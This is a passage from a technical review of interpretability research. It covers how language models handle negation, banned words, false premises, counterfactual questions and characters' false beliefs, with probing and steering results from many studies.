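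When Gemma repeated its answer, the same changes were present but weaker. Attention to words like "Spain" fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. Strengthening the changes in the selected heads and neurons reduced repetition from 100% to 57.6%. Yoon and colleagues then trained the model to make larger shifts when it was more confident in the original answer. The share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on held-out questions from the training benchmark, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five benchmarks. It is unclear why the shift is sometimes too weak. Stronger retrieval of the original answer by the selected heads in failed cases would explain it, but the researchers did not find this in any of the four models they checked.

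The general signal is also less clear in other models. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracting the mean change at layer 24 had no effect, but subtracting it at layer 14 moved the scores on two benchmarks about a fifth of the way back.

### Do the different questions explain the different results?

The prompts probably explain part of the difference. Things that are not gases have familiar names, "solid" and "liquid", so a model can easily have a direction that represents them. No common concept covers every city except Madrid, and a model that has to name one can give a default city without representing "not Madrid". Zhou and colleagues' prompts therefore provide more existing concepts for construction to use.

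The two papers also disagree less than their main claims suggest. In both, information about the negation passes through neighbouring words before it reaches the last token, and the model lowers one answer while raising others. Yoon and colleagues describe their work as a finer-grained study of the same two processes. The experiments also differ in that Zhou and colleagues compared two given answers in base models, whereas Yoon and colleagues let instruction-tuned models write their own answers.

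The explanations of failure may also partly overlap. An attention head that brings in "frog" because the prompt mentions amphibians works much like one that brings in "Madrid" because the prompt mentions Spain. Zhou and colleagues improved the answers by disabling such heads. In Yoon and colleagues' successful cases, the heads had already shifted most of their attention away from "Spain". Asking the same model both kinds of question would test whether the explanations overlap.

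Withdrawing attention is a form of gated suppression, which would also work for the cup sentence. Yoon and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from changes in how much the heads attended to words like "Spain", and much less from changes in the information stored there. This kind of suppression leaves the unwanted answer in place, so the model could still retrieve it for a later question.

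Evidence from an older model adds little. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 sentence pairs and attributes negation to a few heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small. Its score is the log-probability of a target word in the affirmative sentence minus its log-probability in the negated one, and a positive score counts as a failure. But "France" should become less likely when "Paris is the capital of" changes to "Paris is not the capital of", so the correct behavior would count as a failure. By this standard, GPT-2 failed on every sentence about capitals. Disabling the heads raised the score on the paper's own sentences and slightly lowered it, from 0.762 to 0.755, on natural text. These results show that the heads affect the output, but not that they process negation.

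### Forbidding a word

Suppression is clearest when a prompt forbids the right answer. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2 chat models to complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" while forbidding one word. On average, forbidding the right answer (here, "California") lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one, such as "Florida".

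The researchers split the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLPs and the initial embedding. They copied the outputs of individual components at the last token from the run that forbade "California" into the run that forbade "Florida". Copying 35 components (28 heads and 7 MLPs) was enough to reproduce the full suppression. The 13-billion-parameter model needed 36 components, and the 70-billion-parameter model needed 34.

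The ten most important heads gave on average 19.6% of their attention to the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the other heads, and they tended to lower the score of whatever word they attended to. They attended to the forbidden word more when it was the right answer, so the suppression depended on context. The 35 components did not all work the same way. The top head gave 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, but another important head gave it only 0.04%. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain why even one suppressing head attends where it does. They measured only what each component adds directly to the final vector, so their count leaves out earlier parts that supply the information about which word to suppress.

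Bans often fail, especially when the forbidden word is the obvious answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with and without the instruction not to use the expected word. If P₀ is the word's probability without the ban, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the chance of a violation was approximately

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

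The formula gives about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. It describes averages well but leaves much of the variation between individual prompts unexplained.

For words with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 on average when it worked and by 0.19 when it failed. Some of this gap is expected, because failure means the model wrote the word, and the word has to remain probable for that to happen. Without the ban, the word's probability rises across the layers in almost the same way in both groups. With the ban, the groups separate only in the last six layers, 22 to 27. In failures, the MLPs in these layers promote the word more strongly and attention suppresses it less. Interchange interventions confirmed that these layers carry the effect of the instruction.

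Listing forbidden words in the prompt can stop a model from using them more reliably than suppressing those words inside the model. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using a list of related words. Gemma 3-4B was given 194 Italian cards. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, 34.0% of the descriptions followed the rules. Steering the model away from directions that stood for those words raised this to 55.7%, while listing the words in the prompt raised it to 91.2%. The gap suggests that bans do not work by lowering a concept inside the model, but the steering was crude. It used a direction found from a single sentence for each word and changed only one layer.

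### Does forbidding a concept make it more active?

People who try not to think of a white bear may find the thought harder to avoid, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. A prompt that forbids a language model to use a word also mentions that word, and the mention alone may make the word more likely. To show that the ban itself causes rebound, researchers have to compare this prompt with one that mentions the word without forbidding it.

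Rana compared prompts that banned a word with prompts that did not. The ban raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Naming a word can therefore backfire, but in most failures the ban lowered the word's probability, just not enough. Attention did not explain the difference between failures and successes, because the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

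Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report more widespread rebound. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." After the ban comes up to 1,024 tokens of other text, which is related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or repetitive. They tested nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, and defined rebound as

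Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(word | ℓ) − average log₂ p(word | longest texts)

where ℓ is the relative length of the text after the ban and "longest" means the top 5%. Most models showed positive values soon after the ban. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. Related text generally produced the most rebound and repetition the least, but Bloom-560M had slightly more total rebound with repetition than with related text.

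This measure compares a recent ban with a distant one. A word that appeared recently is often more likely to appear again, so a plain mention of sheep might produce the same pattern. The results show that the word becomes less likely as the ban gets further back in the text, but not that banning the word made it more likely than mentioning it would have.

Mann and colleagues also disabled the heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 30% of the heads lowered the probability of the forbidden word, 27% raised it and the rest had little effect. Early layers mostly suppressed the word, and the heads that raised its probability most were in layers 12 to 17. As in Llama-2, a few heads accounted for most of the effect.

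Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, did include a plain mention of the concept. They combined 17 concepts with 136 prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment." They either left each prompt unchanged or added "Include white bear in the description", "Do not mention white bear", a ban on a description of the bear, or a ban on something unrelated. They trained probes to detect the concept in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

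On final-layer activations from the tokens associated with the concept, the probes scored an average of 0.870 when the prompt asked for the bear, 0.846 when it forbade the bear and 0.258 when it did not mention the bear. The concept was therefore almost as recoverable when banned as when requested. The scores fell in the same order in Llama, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT when the ban described the concept without naming it, so the probes were not just detecting the name. However, a description still identifies the concept, and the experiment does not show that the model used the information the probes found.

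Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their results do not support rebound in general. There were exceptions in early layers, the largest at layer 3, where the score at the last token was 0.667 after a ban on the white bear and 0.366 after a request to include it. Position may explain this difference, because the ban ends with "white bear" and the request ends with "description".

The study also reports that forbidden concepts influenced what the model wrote. Texts written under a ban scored 0.284 for similarity to the forbidden concept, compared with 0.275 for texts written with no added instruction. But texts written under an unrelated ban, such as one on flowers, scored 0.299. Forbidding the white bear therefore produced text slightly less similar to white bears than forbidding something else did, which is the opposite of a rebound effect.

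## How do models handle a premise that contradicts what they know?

The phrase "not red" rules out an answer, and both colours in the cup sentence appear in the prompt. A false premise in the prompt, such as "Google developed the iPhone", instead supplies an answer that conflicts with facts the model learned in training and stores in its weights.

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for three tasks of this kind:

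- **Repetition.** The prompt states "iPhone was developed by Google", and the model completes the same sentence a second time. It can answer "Google" just by copying.
- **What-if reasoning.** The model has to work out which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The prompt doesn't mention where the tower is, so the model must combine the premise with a stored fact.
- **Counterfactual inference**, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it. A plant received 2 litres of water and grew 8 centimetres. How much would the same plant have grown with 5 litres? The model must infer what else affected this plant, such as its soil, and hold that fixed.

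A model could repeat false statements perfectly and fail at the other two tasks, so success at one is weak evidence about the rest.

### Recall against copying

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Two mechanisms that earlier researchers had studied separately give different answers here. Recall uses "iPhone" to retrieve "Apple" from the weights, while copying finds the same words earlier in the prompt and repeats the word that followed them, "Google". In GPT-2, the copied word scored higher than the stored one on 96% of prompts.

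They traced the competition by applying the logit lens at every layer and token, and to the outputs of individual heads and MLPs. In GPT-2's early layers, "Apple" scored highest at the word "iPhone", and "Google" scored highest at "Google" itself. Later attention layers brought both to the last token. "Google" scored higher than "Apple" after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to this difference than the MLPs did.

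A few attention heads had most of the influence. Several in the second half of the network pushed the prediction towards "Google", while two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of all the contributions against it. These two heads attended to "Google" and did little to raise the score of "Apple". When the model answered with the stored fact, "Apple", it was largely because they had lowered the score of "Google".

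Ortu and colleagues tested this by multiplying the two heads' attention to "Google" by 5. A head's effect grows in proportion to its attention. Suppose a head takes 1 point off the score for "Google", which still leads "Apple" by 3. With five times the attention, the head takes off 5 points, and "Google" trails by 1, although the score for "Apple" has not changed. In GPT-2, the change raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Disabling the two heads in GPT-2 lowered the share from 4.13% to 0.65%.

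### What the replication found

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and found a problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model knew. But without the false statement, GPT-2's top answer was correct on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia's on 9,137 of its own. If a model never learned a fact, its copying the false answer doesn't show that copying overrode recall.

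With corrected data, the main results held for both models. Attention still mattered more than the MLPs, and a few heads still opposed copying by lowering the copied word's score. But the claim that the stored answer is concentrated at the subject of the sentence did not hold in Pythia, and the original paper's results had not shown it either.

The results were much weaker in Llama 3.1-8B. Only one head strongly favoured copying. Disabling it, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the stored answer, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the choice between the two answers depends on more heads in this model, or the logit lens misses the important ones. About half of each answer's final score appeared only in the last layer, and the method doesn't explain this.

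The original result depended heavily on verbatim repetition in the prompt. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" should have favoured the true answer, but GPT-2's share of factual answers fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. The model seems to have been finishing a repeated sentence rather than following an instruction. When the second sentence became a question, "What company developed iPhone?", the share of factual answers was 49.8%.

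These question prompts also show what rescaling the two heads can and cannot do:

| GPT-2's answer to the question | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False statement | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

The heads nearly eliminated the copied answer, but the model usually replaced it with some third word rather than the recalled answer. One would expect this if the heads suppress copying without strengthening recall.

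Even some of the apparent recall may be copying. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and many product names contain the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model could copy the answer from the subject. After rescaling, the true answer became more common than the false one in only three subject categories, including vehicles and computers. The false answer still dominated for questions about artists or law.

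### Conflict between prompt and memory in newer models

Later researchers sort attention heads into context heads, which favour the prompt's answer, and memory heads, which favour the stored one. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, looked for both in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They ranked heads by how much a small change in each head's output would shift the gap between the two answers' scores, then replaced the output of each of the top five context heads with its average. The share of prompts on which the base models repeated the false statement fell by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Doing the same to five randomly chosen heads from the same half of the network changed that share by at most 3 points on average. Disabling the memory heads had smaller effects.

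The result for Llama-3.2-3B makes it less likely that the Llama family has no specialised heads. The replication used a larger Llama model, but it also changed only one or two heads at a time and chose them by their direct effect on the output, so it would have missed a head that works mainly through later layers. However, specialised heads do not necessarily have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) cites an earlier finding that context and memory heads can switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Pandere and colleagues also describe the most influential heads as performing both roles at once.

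Pandere and colleagues compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version. The same attention heads mattered in both, but tuning made the models less likely to repeat a falsehood stated in a single sentence. Base models repeated it on 65 to 87% of prompts, and tuned models on 22 to 37%. When a short passage supported the falsehood with invented evidence, both kinds repeated it on 88 to 100% of prompts.

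This effect of tuning varies between model families. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question. Tuning made the Ministral-3 Instruct models answer from memory more often, by 21 points on average, but it made Qwen3 models do so less often, by 13 points. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question alone could change this rate by up to 95 points. The detailed passage had the most consistent effect, making the prompt's answer more likely in all 31 models. In every family, the scores of the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

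#### Suppressing the stored answer

The heads in GPT-2 lowered the answer from the prompt. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) found that models that accept both text and images can instead suppress the stored answer. Each prompt made a false claim about a person, building or artwork, then either named the subject or showed a picture of it, and asked about the claim. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture.

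In ordinary recall, early and middle MLPs add stored facts to the vector at the subject's name, and later attention heads pick out the one the question needs. Paraselli and colleagues used two interventions to find out how a false statement interferes with this in three of the models:

1. They stopped the tokens of the subject's name from attending to the false statement. The scores shifted strongly toward the stored answer.
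2. They repeated this while holding the MLP outputs at those tokens to their original values. Most of the shift disappeared.

The false statement therefore acts mainly by weakening the MLPs' recall, because attention brings in the conflicting information early enough. With pictures, blocking attention to the false statement had little effect. The models take several layers to identify what a picture shows, and Paraselli and colleagues conclude that by then it is too late to suppress recall. As this account predicts, disabling the early or middle MLPs at the picture's tokens moved the models toward the answer in the prompt.

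This is gated suppression, but its importance varies with the model and the type of fact. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed little difference between names and pictures, and most models followed the prompt about birth years with both names and pictures.

Models sometimes fail to recall what they know even when the context doesn't contradict it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which six models, when given an unrelated passage first, abandoned over 60% of the answers they had previously given correctly. The stored information may still be present in such cases, since a correct answer can appear inside the model without becoming its output. *CoRect* (2026) used the logit lens to identify 282 errors in which the correct answer scored highly in earlier layers but was not the final output. In 128 of them, it ranked first until the last layer.

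Models may handle conflicts between two stored facts differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looked for a common set of attention heads that handles contradictions within a model's training data and did not find one. The search used a coarse method and left out the MLPs, so a shared mechanism could still exist.

### Changing one fact and keeping the rest

To repeat a fact, a model only has to choose between the prompt and its memory, but it needs both to answer the Eiffel Tower question. It has stored that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France. The premise replaces the second fact by putting Paris in Italy, but the model still needs the first to answer "Italy." A mechanism that suppressed everything the model had stored about Paris would also remove the link between Paris and the tower.

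*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) describes two ways a model can fail: it can ignore the premise or follow it blindly. The Eiffel Tower question detects only the first failure, because a model that blindly follows the premise can still answer correctly by repeating "Italy" from the prompt. Detecting both failures requires several kinds of question.

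| Premise and question | Ignoring the premise | Repeating the premise | Changing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Italy. Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France (wrong) | Italy (right) | Italy (right) |
| Paris is in Spain. What language do people speak there? | French (wrong) | Spain (wrong) | Spanish (right) |
| New York is in Canada. Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France (right) | Canada (wrong) | France (right) |

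In the last row, the model also has to identify the premise as irrelevant, which requires working out that the tower's location depends on Paris and not on New York.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes. Accuracy was at least 90% when the premise agreed with common knowledge, such as that heavy rain causes flooding. It was 60 to 75% when the premise added something new, such as that rain makes a boy named Timmy eat vegetables. It fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when the premise contradicted common knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions.

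The result for contradictions is hard to interpret. In one example, the premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the model has to decide whether rain promotes cactus growth. The expected answer assumes that bigger deserts mean more cacti, but a careful reader could dispute that. The prompt also asked whether one event "logically" causes another and invited the model to go beyond the given context, so it was not entirely clear how much real-world knowledge the model should apply.

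#### Training a model to override selectively

A second experiment avoids these ambiguities. Yamin and colleagues generated an artificial network of facts, each linking two entities by a relation. They trained small transformers on it until the models could chain two facts into a conclusion they had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of questions whose premise changed the first fact in the chain, the second fact, or neither.

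Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This always works when the premise changes the second fact, because the new entity is then the answer. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though a third of the training examples were of this kind. Models fine-tuned on a different task, writing out both steps of the chain, reached 100% accuracy, so the difficulty was specific to learning when to override a fact.

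Transformers can nevertheless learn the task. Mixing counterfactual questions into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, brought accuracy close to 100% even on the hardest type of question. Marking those questions with a special token made learning faster. The failure after fine-tuning therefore reflects how the models learned, not a limit on what the architecture can compute.

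The small models followed premises too readily, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the most trouble when a premise contradicted their stored facts. Yamin and colleagues suggest that commercial models' training rewards factual accuracy, which would favour those facts, but they did not test this explanation.

More recent models still have difficulty with long what-if questions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1. One common fault was "premise drift", in which an answer returns to real-world assumptions. Another model graded the answers for supported causal links and coverage of a rubric, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

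#### Undoing the change

Compiling what-if questions with known answers takes a lot of work. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a test called double counterfactual consistency, which doesn't require known answers. The model answers a question, changes one of the question's assumptions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. It passes if the first and third answers match.

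For example, 3 boxes of 4 pens contain 12 pens. If each box held 5, there would be 15, and changing the number per box back to 4 should give 12 again. In the failures Lin and colleagues examined, models often made the change correctly but did not reverse it. One model restated the change instead.

A model can pass the test for the wrong reason. If it ignored both changes, it would answer 12 each time and be consistent. It can also copy its first answer when writing the third, because the first is still in its context. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. When they used consistency as a training reward, they had to stop training early to keep models from learning only to make the two answers match.

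Lin and colleagues also used the test as a filter, resampling each response until its first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This improved accuracy for most of their six small models on school mathematics problems with an added condition that changed the reasoning. On questions about short computer programs, only the Llama models benefited. Most models were more accurate than consistent on the original mathematics problems, but generally more consistent than accurate on the programming questions.

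### Inferring the hidden circumstances

The pen problem states everything that matters. Pearl's kind of counterfactual also involves something unobserved, which the model has to infer from what actually happened. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, turned this into a regression task with a known right answer. Each observation follows

y = βx + u

where β is the same for every pair in a prompt, and u, the noise, differs from pair to pair. The prompt lists several pairs, points to one of them and gives a new value of x. The model has to predict what y would have been for that pair.

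Suppose that x is the water a plant gets in litres, y is its growth in centimetres, and the prompt lists the pairs (1, 3), (2, 8) and (3, 7). The best-fitting line is y = 2x + 2, so β is 2 and the average noise is 2. The question is how much the second plant would have grown with 5 litres.

1. Infer the hidden circumstances. Water accounts for 2 × 2 = 4 of this plant's 8 centimetres, so u = 4.
2. Change one variable. Set x to 5 and leave u alone.
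3. Predict. The plant would have grown 2 × 5 + 4 = 14 centimetres.

For a new plant, the best prediction would be 2 × 5 + 2 = 12 centimetres. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained to predict the results of actions from ordinary observations cannot, on its own, answer a counterfactual question about a particular case, because it averages over the hidden circumstances. The paper corrects the ordinary prediction by adding the difference between the observed and predicted outcomes. The second plant grew 8 centimetres when the line predicted 6, and the extra 2 centimetres reveal something about that particular plant. The corrected answer is therefore 12 + (8 − 6) = 14 centimetres.

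Miller and colleagues point out that the three steps reduce to a single formula:

y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

In the example, this is 8 + 2 × (5 − 2) = 14. The noise u no longer appears in the expression, so a model can answer correctly without explicitly representing it, as long as it finds the right pair and estimates β. The same reduction works for many other functions, provided each observed pair is compatible with only one value of the noise.

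#### Which parts of the transformer matter

Miller and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sequences of such numbers. The correct answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 169, so always answering 0 would give a mean squared error of 169. A standard 12-layer transformer did far better, and its error fell as the prompt included more pairs.

They then trained versions with parts missing. A model with MLPs but no attention did no better than always answering 0, however many pairs it saw. Models with attention but no MLPs learned the task, although those with fewer layers had larger errors than the standard transformer. The MLP-only model was bound to fail because the last token can't access the observed pairs without attention, so its failure doesn't show that attention performs the whole calculation in a standard model. Three kinds of recurrent network, which pass information along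 the sequence without attention, also learned the task.

To compare depths, Miller and colleagues arranged a total of eight attention heads in one, two, four or eight layers. Error fell as depth increased, with and without MLPs. The one-layer model did no better with 50 pairs than with 1, which suggests that it could not use the other pairs to estimate β. Finding the indicated pair, estimating β and combining the results may have to happen in sequence, with later heads using the output of earlier ones.

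Each sequence drew its β and noise from a distribution with its own setting, and models also needed training that covered roughly ten or more settings to do well. Full transformers also learned versions with curved functions or multiplied noise, with a squared error 18 to 71 times smaller than the variance of the answers.

These models processed only numbers and were trained on the correct answers to counterfactual questions, which ordinary text rarely supplies. The experiments show that a transformer can learn Pearl's kind of inference, but they do not show that language models learn it from text. Because Miller and colleagues compared separately trained models instead of swapping activations within one, they did not establish where a successful model stores β or whether it computes u.

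## Can a character's belief be read off from the model's activations?

A language model might answer questions about Anna without an explicit record of her belief, just as a transformer can answer Pearl's kind of counterfactual without representing the noise. Researchers can use probes to test whether a character's belief is readable from the activations.

### One probe for each attention head

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tried this on Mistral-7B-Instruct with stories from BigToM, a collection of false-belief tasks. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement about the pitcher follows the story. Each statement has one label for whether Noor, the protagonist, believes it and another for whether it is true from the point of view of an all-seeing "oracle".

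| Noor sees the swap | The statement names | True for Noor | True for the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
| no | oat milk | yes | no |

The researchers recorded each attention head's output at the last token and trained two probes per head, one for each label. Probes on many heads beyond the first layers predicted the oracle's label accurately. For Noor's label, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

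A statement is true for Noor when either it names almond milk or Noor missed the swap, but not both. To get her label right, a head again has to compute the exclusive-or of two facts. If a head only added the two facts together, a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% if the cases are equally common. The best heads therefore seem to hold the result of the exclusive-or.

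That result still doesn't show that the model stores a record of Noor's belief. The probe decodes whether Noor believes a given statement, and the model may work that out only when it reaches the statement. A stored record such as "Noor, pitcher, oat milk" would have to be decodable before any statement appeared.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a four-way probe on each head to pick the right row of the table's last two columns. This worked for some heads too, mostly in the middle layers. The outputs of those heads therefore distinguish cases where Noor and the oracle agree from cases where they differ, which comes close to Wimmer and Perner's requirement that a belief's wrongness be explicit. But the oracle's label records only what is true in the story, not what the model believes, so these results don't establish the stronger conclusion of a recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*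 (2026), that the tested models can appreciate that someone else's belief differs from their own.

### Steering along the probes' directions

To test whether these heads affect the answer, Zhu and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes and added a vector to each head's output:

α σ θ

θ is the direction the probe learned, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. They then asked Mistral and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat what the protagonist believes. In the table, "both" is the percentage of stories for which a model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

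| Vector added | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

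Steering Mistral along the direction that decodes the protagonist's belief had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that a stronger signal for the oracle's view masked the effect. Steering along the last direction, from the four-way probe, nearly doubled the share of stories Mistral got entirely right. In DeepSeek, it raised false-belief accuracy by 27 points but left the share of stories entirely right almost unchanged.

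The added vector is the same for every story, so it carries no information about what Noor believes, but it can correct a bias. Suppose a positive score means that the model gives the answer that matches reality, and the score is 3 when Noor saw the swap and 1 when Noor missed it. The model answers "almond milk" both times. Subtracting 2 changes the scores to 1 and −1, so both answers are now right. This works only because the scores already differed. If both had been 3, no constant could have made both answers right. Mistral seems to have had a usable difference in many stories, while DeepSeek seems to have had one in few stories beyond those it already answered correctly.

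The direction also transferred weakly to other questions. On questions about what the protagonist would do, Mistral's "both" score rose from 26% to 33%. On questions that required inferring a belief from the protagonist's actions, it rose from 16% to 22%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

### Beliefs in video

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that accept both video and text. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with matching descriptions. Two agents move among three rooms, and a closed door blocks an agent's view. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many attention heads from the middle layers onward could separate correct from incorrect examples. However, an example counted as incorrect if it had either the wrong agent's perspective or the wrong conclusion, so the probes do not show whether a head encodes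 the perspective or the conclusion.

Steering along the probes' directions raised the share of pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly from 0.8 to 22.0% in LLaVA-Next-Video and from 23.6 to 31.2% in Qwen2-VL. Independent guesses between two options would get both right 25% of the time. LLaVA's score before steering suggests that it nearly always gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed. Steering reduced this tendency, but LLaVA still scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On questions about one agent's belief about another's belief, steering raised the scores from 0.2 to 10.2% in LLaVA and from 15.4 to 24.2% in Qwen2-VL.

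GridToM also shows why false-belief questions need true-belief controls. Given both video and text, GPT-4o answered every first-order false-belief question correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. It attributed a false belief even to agents who could see through the open door.

### Depth, size and wording

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the BigToM probing with 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It probed the residual stream at each layer instead of separate heads. The oracle's label was generally readable from the first layers, and accuracy reached 95% even in the smallest model. The protagonist's label became readable only in the middle layers. Accuracy on this label rose with model size, to about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which had much less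 training data. Chat fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 but very little in the 70-billion-parameter one.

The difference in depth may reflect how hard each label is to compute, rather than separate ways of handling reality and other people's beliefs. The swap always happens in these stories, so a probe can find the oracle's label by detecting whether the statement names the milk that appears later in the text. The protagonist's label requires the exclusive-or, a harder computation that would take more layers even if it had nothing to do with beliefs.

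Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the probes detect structured belief representations rather than spurious patterns. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, and probes restricted to the main directions of variation in the activations kept most of their accuracy. These controls make it unlikely that the probes memorised examples. They do not rule out that the probes rely on another feature that correlates with the real labels, because shuffling the labels removes that correlation too.

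Rewording the prompt had very different effects on the two labels:

- Ten random tokens before the statement generally lowered accuracy for the protagonist.
- An extra statement from an unrelated story lowered it in every model.
- A note that the statement referred to the end of the story should have removed an ambiguity, but it did not help.
- A sentence giving the protagonist's initial belief ("Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk") raised accuracy.

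Accuracy for the oracle stayed high, falling only to about 95% with the unrelated statement. If the model kept a stable record of Noor's belief, ten meaningless tokens should not make that record harder to read.

The researchers then tried to correct wrong answers by adding a steering vector to the residual stream while the model processed its answer. They built the vector from pairs of right and wrong answers to the same story. In Llama-2-13B-chat, it raised the share of stories for which the model got both versions right from 47% to 91%. The head-by-head method used by Zhu and colleagues reached 59%. When the model had to infer a belief from actions, the same steering vector raised the score from 31% to 87%.

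Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But it also improved answers to control questions about stories in which the event was irrelevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. Since the vector comes from comparing right answers with wrong ones, it may make right answers more likely in general.

### What could and could not happen

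Stories and hypotheticals also contain events that could not occur in reality. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent the difference between these and possible events. They used sentences describing probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as cooling a drink with ice, snow, fire and "yesterday", respectively. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between activations at the full stops of matched sentences. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's activation lay further along the resulting direction.

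In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories at least as well as the probability the model assigned to the whole sentence. They also worked on pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Models distinguished inconceivable events from the rest first, and improbable from impossible events last. This order was the same with increasing model size, layer depth and training time.

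The directions also closely matched human judgments. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what percentage of people would call an event possible. For "clean a cloud", 5% of people did, compared with predictions of 9% from Gemma-2-9B's activations and 57% from its sentence probabilities.

There is some evidence that the directions affect what models write. Gemma-2-2B continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" when unsteered, and with "new song" after the researchers added the vector for impossible events. On average, the impossible vector produced more surprising continuations than the improbable one, and the inconceivable vector produced the most surprising. But the researchers compared steered text with unsteered text, and a random vector of the same size might also have produced surprising text.

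These directions classify events by real-world standards but do not encode the frame in which an event holds. A model reading a fairy tale has to represent both that a talking wolf is impossible in the real world and that the wolf talks in the tale.

### Readable but not passed on

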